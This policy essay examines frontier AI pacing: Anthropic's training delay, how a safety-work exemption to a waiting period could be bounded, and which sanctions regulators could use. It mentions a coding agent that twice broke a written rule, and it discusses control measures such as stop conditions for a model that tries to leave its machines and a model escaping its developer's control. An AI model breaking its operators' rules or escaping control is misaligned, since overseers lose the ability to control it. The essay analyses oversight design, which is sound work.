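*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

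There is some evidence that a wait would affect the pace of development. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay, adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

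Even without the exception, the terms leave two loopholes. A developer could improve its models in many small steps and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. The law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period. A developer could also use a partly trained model before the waiting period starts, so the ban should begin as soon as any version of the model passes the capability threshold.

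### The case for exempting safety work

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes *safety progress*, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from *capability restraint*, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, and from the ability to evaluate risk. A waiting period is a form of capability restraint, but without an exception it would also delay some safety progress.

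Safety researchers need a new model partly because they want to study it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Amodei compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a strong argument for letting researchers test and examine a new model, but a narrowly worded waiting period wouldn't forbid that, since examining a model doesn't improve its successor.

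The exception matters more when the new model does the research itself. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Anthropic has recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that its models found many of them. If a new model is better at this work, a 90-day ban would leave some such issues unfixed for three months longer.

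If a new model made every kind of research 20 per cent faster, the exception would let safety researchers use it to do 108 days' worth of work at the old pace during a 90-day wait. Capability researchers, who could not use the model, would do 90 days' worth, giving the safety researchers a lead of 18 days. Without the exception, the wait would still delay the next model, but both groups would do 90 days' worth of work.

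That lead depends on keeping the two kinds of work separate. If the company can pass off capability research as safety research, both groups do 108 days' worth of work, as they would with no waiting period.

### Where safety work ends

Some of the most useful methods in AI began as safety research. The standard example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products.

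Many ordinary projects have this double effect:

| Work the new model might do | Benefit for safety | Possible benefit for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up training data | Removes examples that teach harmful behaviour | Better data makes a model more capable |
| Study another model's internal workings | May reveal hidden aims | May show how to make the model more efficient |
| Write harder tests of dangerous abilities | Exposes a danger sooner | Gives engineers a target to train towards |
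| Monitor other AI agents | Catches bad behaviour | Lets the company trust agents with more of its research |
| Look for security holes | Protects the model's weights from thieves | Little, apart from more reliable systems |

Only the last row is fairly easy to classify. The researchers' intentions don't help much, because an honest researcher can intend to improve safety and also improve capability.

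Anthropic currently decides which work counts as safety work. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends, but Tech Trenches objects that the essay mentions nobody who would check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. The commentary's author runs coding agents under written rules, and one agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters. He concludes that a rule works only if software enforces it. His experience with an agent is weak evidence about a company's staff, but he is right that outsiders currently cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

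An embedded evaluator is the obvious remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators excellent, but believes it has not been fully carried out in practice. Evaluators have not received the full access of an employee because companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts audits and risk reports, since a company can meet those requirements on paper unless somebody gives them "teeth". Both doubts apply to the safety exception. An evaluator who can see a project's description but not its code can't tell whether the work will improve the next model.

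Häggström objects that the wait is too short. He assumes, which he considers generous, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days of delay. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, without waiting for its competitors, so a better-drafted exception would hardly satisfy him. His calculation also assumes that no progress happens during a wait, so even 84 days would be an overestimate if the exception allowed some.

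According to The Straits Times, Amodei replied that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. This is true, but the benefit is small. A 14-day trial could be useful if regulators learned from it how to run a longer wait, for instance by seeing how often staff disagreed about what counted as safety work. For that, Anthropic would have to keep records and let someone outside the company read them.

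Similar gaps affect most ideas for slowing AI. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing the frontier meant or how it would work. It warned that unless this was worked out, policymakers would hastily adopt a flawed version. The waiting period answers part of this complaint, but its exception still needs drafting.

### Limiting the exception by computing power

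A legislature can limit the damage from a vague boundary by capping how much work the exception covers. California may adopt a related cap. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has recommended that the state legislature authorize limits on the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research.

A cap limits capability research even if the regulator can't tell it from safety research. If exempt work may use up to 5 per cent of a company's research computing power, and every exempt project is really capability research, the company can do at most 4.5 days' worth of full-scale work during a 90-day wait. A cap of 25 per cent would allow 22.5 days' worth.

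These figures are probably too low, because a company would choose its most promising projects first, and the first 5 per cent of computing power might produce 20 per cent of the useful ideas. A cap should count both the computing power the new model uses and the power used to run the experiments it designs, because an experiment designed in ten minutes might run for a week on other computers.

If the cap in California's version covered all research by AI systems, safety projects would compete with capability projects for the same allowance, and a company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety projects. A separate, limited allowance for safety work would avoid this.

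### An illustrative order

An order could grant an exemption to Tarnbrook, the invented developer whose older model writes malware. The following text is an illustration and doesn't come from any government or company.

1. *Purpose.* During the 90-day wait, Tarnbrook may use its new model only to find and repair the fault that makes its older model write malware.
2. *Staff.* Twelve named employees may use the new model. They may not work on a future frontier model until the wait ends.
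3. *Computing power.* The project may use up to 10,000 tasks and 50,000 chip-hours, including experiments that the new model designs. All of the work must take place on machines with no network connection.
4. *Results.* Until the wait ends, Tarnbrook may use the project's code, data and methods only to repair the older model.
5. *Logs.* Software records every task, who started it, how long it ran and which files left the machines. Project staff can't alter the record.
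6. *Evaluator.* The regulator chooses an evaluator, who may read all logs and code, question staff, repeat tests and stop the work.
7. *Publication.* Tarnbrook publishes the purpose, dates and limits before it starts. Within 30 days of the end, it publishes a summary of the results, including any gain in capability, and the evaluator may add comments.
8. *Expiry.* The order ends after 30 days, or earlier if the repair succeeds. Tarnbrook must make a new application to continue.
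9. *Stop conditions.* Tarnbrook stops at once if the new model tries to leave its machines, if more than an hour of logs is missing, if results reach the team building the next model, or if the repair raises the older model's coding score by more than three percentage points. Only the regulator can let the work resume.

Each clause blocks a particular abuse, but most leave some room for another:

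| Clause | Abuse it prevents | Abuse that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Calling any useful project safety work | Choosing a repair method because it will also help the next model |
| Staff | Lending the model to the capability teams | Passing on ideas in conversation |
| Computing power | Running a large research programme in disguise | Finding one valuable idea in a handful of tasks |
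| Results | Feeding the project's code or data into the next model | Using remembered methods without recording their origin |
| Logs | Using the model secretly on the approved machines | Running a hidden copy elsewhere |
| Evaluator | Letting Tarnbrook judge its own work | Overwhelming the evaluator with technical detail |
| Publication | Keeping the exemption or its benefits quiet | Writing a summary too vague to be useful |
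| Expiry | Turning a brief project into a permanent one | Applying again for each new fault |
| Stop conditions | Carrying on after a clear warning | Testing too little to notice the warning |

The limit on computing power is tight. Fifty thousand chip-hours would keep about 70 chips busy for 30 days. If Tarnbrook owned 200,000 chips, the project could use roughly one part in 3,000 of their capacity over that time. Tarnbrook could not hide a serious research programme in an allowance that small, so the danger comes almost entirely from people taking ideas out of the building, which logs cannot record.

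The staff clause reduces that danger, though companies may find it awkward. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more, including several senior capability leads. Their skills are useful in safety work, but they also know which of its results would help their old teams. A strict regulator would make them wait before returning to capability work. If the wait were too long, the best researchers might refuse to take part.

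A hidden copy of a model's weights is easier to deal with. Anthropic keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, which suggests that developers can confine a model to particular machines. If they do, the evaluator could check the access records for every copy of the weights as well as the approved project's logs.

The clause on results does the most to solve the boundary problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Tarnbrook might discover that its older model writes malware because of a scoring error in its training. Correcting the error would stop the malware but also raise the model's coding score from 61 to 66 per cent. Under the stop conditions, Tarnbrook would have to halt and report the gain. The regulator should let it release the repaired model, because customers are safer with it, but bar it from using the new scoring method in its next model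 until the wait ends. If the project finished on day 50, the wait would last another 40 days.

The drawback is that Tarnbrook might begin training its next model within those 40 days with the same scoring error, which would build the malware fault in again. The regulator could allow the correction early if the evaluator found that the fault was serious and would be hard to remove later. Early correction would allow some gain in capability, but refusing it would make the next model more dangerous in order to slow it down. Tarnbrook could also postpone the training run, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

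The regulator should also cap the combined total that a company's orders allow during one wait. Twenty orders like this one would give Tarnbrook a million chip-hours and perhaps 240 trained users, even if each project were genuine. The EPA similarly considers combined exposure when several companies want to make the same chemical.

Individual orders would also be too slow for routine work. A company that wants its new model to look for security holes can't apply separately for each of several thousand searches, and a regulator that took 60 days over an application would use up most of a 90-day wait. A law could give standing permission for security searches and for monitoring other models, provided the company kept the same logs and stayed within an overall limit on computing power. The company also couldn't use the monitoring to assign its agents more capability research during the wait.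 Any project that changes how the company trains its models would need an order like Tarnbrook's. The evaluator could sort doubtful cases within a day or two, and require an order if a project's effect on the next model was unclear.

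## What regulators can do when conditions are broken

Conditions like those in Tarnbrook's order deter a developer only if breaking them leaves it worse off than keeping them. Securities regulators can ensure this for a listed company by cutting it off from investors. The common claim that AI regulators have no comparable power over developers is roughly right about California and New York but mostly wrong about the European Commission and the US federal government. Both can take a model off the market, though they would find that power hard to use against an ordinary breach.

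### Sanctions in the securities market

The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. After a hearing, it can revoke the shares' registration, which bars brokers from trading them. Stock exchanges can also act on their own. Nasdaq generally gives a company that misses an annual or quarterly report 60 days to explain how it will catch up, and moves to delist it if the report is still missing about six months after the due date.

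A public company's annual reports must contain accounts checked by an outside auditor. Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. A court can also ban a person from serving as a director or officer of any public company, sometimes for life.

*Disqualification* is the sanction AI rules could copy most easily. A company can't use Rule 506, the main exemption for private share sales, if it or one of its directors, executive officers or large shareholders has recently committed certain offences, such as securities fraud. The bar usually lasts five or ten years. The company can still sell shares, but it has to register them.

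The SEC can waive a disqualification for good cause, and it has often done so for large banks. In May 2015 it granted waivers to several that had just pleaded guilty in a case about rigged currency markets, over Commissioner Kara Stein's dissent. Large firms have little reason to fear a sanction that the regulator routinely lifts for them. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to grant waivers to the few very large developers it oversees.

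### Why market access gives regulators a hold

Securities sanctions work because companies repeatedly sell new shares and bonds, pay staff in shares and use shares to buy other companies. The ban on unregistered sales also strengthens the sanctions. If a company breaks an important condition halfway through an exempt offer, its sales can become unlawful, and buyers generally have a year to demand their money back. A start-up that has raised $5 million and already spent $3 million can't easily repay them.

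American regulators have used this hold to inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, which the Chinese authorities had prevented for years. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if its auditor went uninspected for three years, a period it later cut to two. Well over a hundred companies risked losing their listings, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A similar threat could help an AI regulator get full access for its evaluators.

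Delisting punishes shareholders who may have known nothing about the breach. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that staff had invented a large part of its sales. Its shares lost about three quarters of their value in a day, and Nasdaq delisted them that summer. The company stayed in business and later overtook Starbucks in China, but investors who sold in the panic got nothing from the recovery.

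These sanctions largely don't affect private companies, which have no listing to lose. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, months before it listed, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on its prospectus. OpenAI still has no listed shares. Rules against fraud, however, do apply to private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that had raised more than $700 million, with fraud. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company.

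Disqualification from Rule 506 may be the securities sanction that private AI developers fear most, because they often raise billions under that rule. But the offences that trigger disqualification are mostly financial and don't include breaking an AI safety rule, though Congress could add it.

### The same powers in AI law

AI regulators have few equivalents of these powers:

| What the SEC, an exchange or a court can do | Nearest equivalent for frontier developers in December 2026 |
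|---|---|
| Suspend trading for a short time | The European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model, and fine it for refusing |
| Revoke registration | None, because no developer needs a licence to train or sell a frontier model |
| Delist shares | The Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a model |
| Bar a person from running a company | None in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act |
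| Require audited reports | Illinois's compliance audits from 2028, and external evaluators under the EU code of practice |
| Disqualify an offender from exemptions | No general rule |

California and New York rely mainly on fines. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for hiding an incident, publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own safety framework, according to Kodama and Chen. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a financial technology news site. New York can also act against a large developer that fails to register with the state by 1 January 2027.

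These sums are small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Share of its revenue in the year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.003% |
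| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.07% | 0.009% |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 3% ($138 million) | 0.4% |
| White House Accord | None | 0 | 0 |

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes. The state fines can add up, because each violation counts separately, but even a hundred maximum fines under SB 53 would come to only 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months. A single maximum fine is a somewhat bigger threat to a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, because it equals 0.2 per cent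 of that developer's revenue.

The EU's fine is much larger, but it lags behind a company that grows this fast. A fine imposed in December 2026 depends on revenue in 2025, so Anthropic's maximum is $138 million. In January the maximum jumps to at least $1 billion, because the company had already taken in $33.24 billion by the end of September. (For the practices that the AI Act bans outright, such as social scoring, fines can reach 7 per cent.)

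Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains from the breach and how likely it is to be caught. Tarnbrook expected the 90-day ban to cost it $40 million in sales. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught ignoring the ban, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to make obeying cheaper. A maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't be enough even if Tarnbrook were certain to be caught.

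The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September face no penalty for breaking it. But if a company tells customers that it follows the accord and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, and investors in a listed company could call it a misstatement. Both depend on the false claim, so a company can avoid them by saying nothing about the accord.

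### What a developer loses with its exemption

What a company loses with its exemption depends on whether the default rule is a ban or a paperwork duty:

| Exemption | What the holder can't do after losing it |
|---|---|
| Rule 506, for private share sales | Sell more shares without registering them |
| Zoox's exemption for robotaxis | Put more vehicles that don't meet the standards into paid service |
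| Doctronic's agreement with Utah | Renew prescriptions without a licensed practitioner |
| The EU's exemption for open-source models | Nothing, as long as it writes the technical documentation |
| The EU code's relief for "similarly safe" models | Nothing, as long as it completes the full assessment, including external evaluation |
| A safety exception to a waiting period, if one became law | Use its new model for research until the wait ends |

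Only the two EU exemptions in the table apply to frontier-type models today. A developer that lost either exemption could keep its model on sale, because it needs no licence. The regulator would have to rely on fines for any breach of the default rule.

A waiting period would give the regulator more to withdraw, but the threat of withdrawal would weaken as time passed. Tarnbrook's exemption lasts 30 days. If the evaluator catches a breach on the second day and the regulator withdraws the exemption, the project loses 28 days of work with the new model. By the 28th day it would lose only two, and Tarnbrook may already have what it wanted.

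A regulator could restart the 90-day wait from the date of the breach. If the exemption began on the first day of the wait, a breach on day 28 would keep the model out of company-wide research until day 118, four weeks longer than planned. A later breach brings a longer added delay but a smaller loss from withdrawal of the exemption. The law should allow a restart only for serious breaches, such as using the exempted work to train a successor. A regulator could also disqualify Tarnbrook from exemptions for its next model, which would deter a company that planned to apply again.

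### Governments that can stop a model

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about eight weeks of EU sales. A very determined company might pay the fine and still not comply, though it would risk further proceedings and the loss of cautious customers.

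The United States has no comparable law for AI, but in June 2026, just after Anthropic released its frontier model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and made the company disable the model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, treats the episode as an example of improvised regulation. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, adds that Anthropic also disabled Mythos 5 and that the government had blocked foreign nationals from using the company's best models. Anthropic probably couldn't check every user's nationality quickly, which would explain why Americans lost access too.

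OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's two models in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting.

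This is strong evidence that governments have some power over AI developers, but weaker evidence that a regulator could enforce the conditions of an exemption the same way. A company that breaks a condition needs to know which rule it broke, what it must fix and when it will get its model back. Anthropic had to settle those questions in informal negotiations, without a published standard.

Officials can also easily use unwritten powers against a company for reasons other than a broken condition. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its tools in certain offensive operations. According to Newsbeast, the prospectus warns of selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect staff. A developer that expects punishment for its politics has less reason to behave well on safety,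 because doing so won't protect it.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million of them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic is the first publicly traded company whose main business is frontier models. The article calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, but Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models and have been listed for years.

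Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which listed in June, needed 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warns that it may discover a model's new abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

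The SEC reviews disclosure and can't block an offering just because the product is dangerous, so the sale went ahead. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that warnings that once helped Anthropic's brand are now legal statements it can be held liable for. The warnings also protect the company, because an investor can't easily complain about a danger that the prospectus described.

The training delay shows how the new liability can make a company's statements more believable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Lotz and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also report the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Because a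 false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

Securities law partly answers his objection. If the prospectus contained an important falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering could sue Anthropic without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a false statement in the essay, they would have to prove intent or recklessness. The SEC can sue as well, and it can demand emails and computer records that no journalist could get. It also sues over statements made outside formal filings. In 2018 it sued Elon Musk over Twitter posts about taking Tesla private. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the post of chairman for three years.

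Such a case requires a false statement of fact, and a postponement from November to January is a fact. Amodei's pledge on listing day is much harder to enforce. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary". A court would probably find this too vague to be false. If Anthropic started training early and disclosed it, it would break no securities rule, even if its defences against theft weren't ready.

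Private lawsuits also depend on investors' losses rather than the risk to the public. If Anthropic had secretly kept training, its shareholders might have gained from getting the next model sooner. They would have grounds to sue only if the truth came out and the share price fell. People harmed by the model couldn't sue under securities law unless they also owned the shares.

The share price may become the strongest new pressure on Anthropic. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1 per cent fall would wipe out $11 billion, equal to 11,000 maximum fines under SB 53. The seven co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, so they would lose money too. But investors could also discourage caution by selling when the company slows down. They can't outvote the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, according to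 The Tech Portal. This shields the company from shareholders who want it to move faster or be more careful.

Anthropic also won't need to raise money from the market again very soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering raised about $79 billion more. Of the $895 billion it has committed to spend, mostly on computing, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. A ten-day trading suspension next spring would embarrass the company but wouldn't stop a training run. The threat of a suspension should become stronger over several years, because Anthropic will need investors or lenders to pay for the rest of its commitments.

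### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. American brokers must belong to it, so expulsion usually ends a broker's business. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body for frontier developers. It could fine a company, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar the company from operating. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was promoting a version that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal.

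Thomas's later article describes the design in more detail. Any company that has a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body. Governors from outside the industry would outnumber those from within it by two or three. Staff would examine developers' practices from data selection to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to a government supervisor. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

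Thomas also wants to prevent the industry from writing one weak set of rules and doing nothing more. The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

Under this plan, a developer outside the body couldn't lawfully deploy a frontier model, a ban that current American law lacks. But Congress could attach the same ban to an ordinary agency. Thomas accepts that an agency could in theory have every advantage of a private body, but says Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year, roughly what good AI engineers cost. That is a fair argument about hiring, but it doesn't show that a private body would be stricter.

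The threat of expulsion may also be less credible in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and the customers of an expelled broker can soon find another. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, some with millions of users. Barring one of them would disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies, so officials would hesitate, and the developer would know it. A regulator could more plausibly carry out a threat to suspend a single model or keep a developer's next model off the market.

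The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a proposal for several specialised bodies instead of one. A body for cybersecurity would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks would answer to the health department. Private experts would write standards and run tests, but a government agency would have to make any decision to suspend a model or exclude a company, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

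The proposal rests partly on *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body would face the same limit, which matters most when a dangerous model must be stopped quickly. The government should therefore order any emergency suspension itself from the start.

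Specialisation among regulators has a drawback for frontier models. One model may be able to both write malware and design pathogens, so its developer would answer to several regulators, and some risks might not be covered by any of them. For example, neither the cybersecurity agency nor the health agency is clearly responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control or speeds up research on its successor. The proposal assigns some shared questions, such as capability thresholds, to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would probably need to take on these risks too.

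A more basic objection is that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument in a court brief, and FINRA continues to operate. A board that the president can't dismiss is central to Thomas's plan, but Morgan thinks the Constitution forbids this independence. Leaving every coercive decision to properly appointed officials would reduce the legal risk but increase political influence over enforcement.

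### Contracts, computing power and the power to stop a model

A government can impose some conditions as a customer. Thomas suggests that the president could make compliance with approved standards a condition of federal contracts, without waiting for Congress. This would work on developers that sell a lot to the government but would have little effect on those that sell mainly to consumers. The condition would also end when the contract does. Officials can also use purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

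Restricting access to computing power would give regulators more leverage, because developers need it every day and a few companies supply much of it. A law could forbid data centres from running a frontier developer's training jobs while the developer is in serious breach of its exemption. The rule would cover private companies as well as listed ones. Thomas proposes the milder step of having suppliers collect a levy that funds the regulator and block foreign models that haven't passed its tests.

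Suppliers of computing power would be reluctant to cut off a developer, however. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, and each holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Cutting it off would reduce both their rental income and the value of their stakes, so the law would have to require suppliers to act and penalise those that didn't. A developer with its own data centres would need a separate rule.

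British MPs have proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could challenge an order in the High Court. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has rejected the idea of a kill switch.

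Britain has expert testers in its AI Security Institute, but they depend on developers' cooperation. Its regulators can't test a model before release or prevent the release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In November the House of Commons business committee's report *Guardrails for Growth* listed ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

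Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. The committee found that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company can't control.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed that people should be able to intervene in AI systems and that independent experts should assess developers. He is seeking international agreement on this by November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That timetable is slow, since Britain could give its own regulator the power to intervene without an international agreement.

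A power to stop models can also be too narrow to enforce ordinary conditions. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Tarnbrook secretly used its exempted model to train a successor, the regulator could rarely prove a danger of that size in time. It would need a power to stop only the exempted work, at once, while the company's other products stayed on sale. A court could review the order within days, and a mistaken order would briefly delay one Tarnbrook project.

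Severe sanctions also give a company a reason to hide its mistakes. Australia plans a new regulator with "significant penalties" for frontier developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee there has recommended limiting how far the authorities can use information against a company that volunteers it. The government didn't mention this protection when it announced the penalties, but it has separately agreed to explore something similar for incident reports.

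An exemption could make the same distinction. If Tarnbrook reported within a day that an engineer had mistakenly connected an isolated machine to the internet, the regulator might stop the project for a week while the evaluator checked for damage. If the evaluator found the connection in the logs a month later and Tarnbrook had known about it the whole time, the company should lose its exemption and the right to apply for one for its next model.
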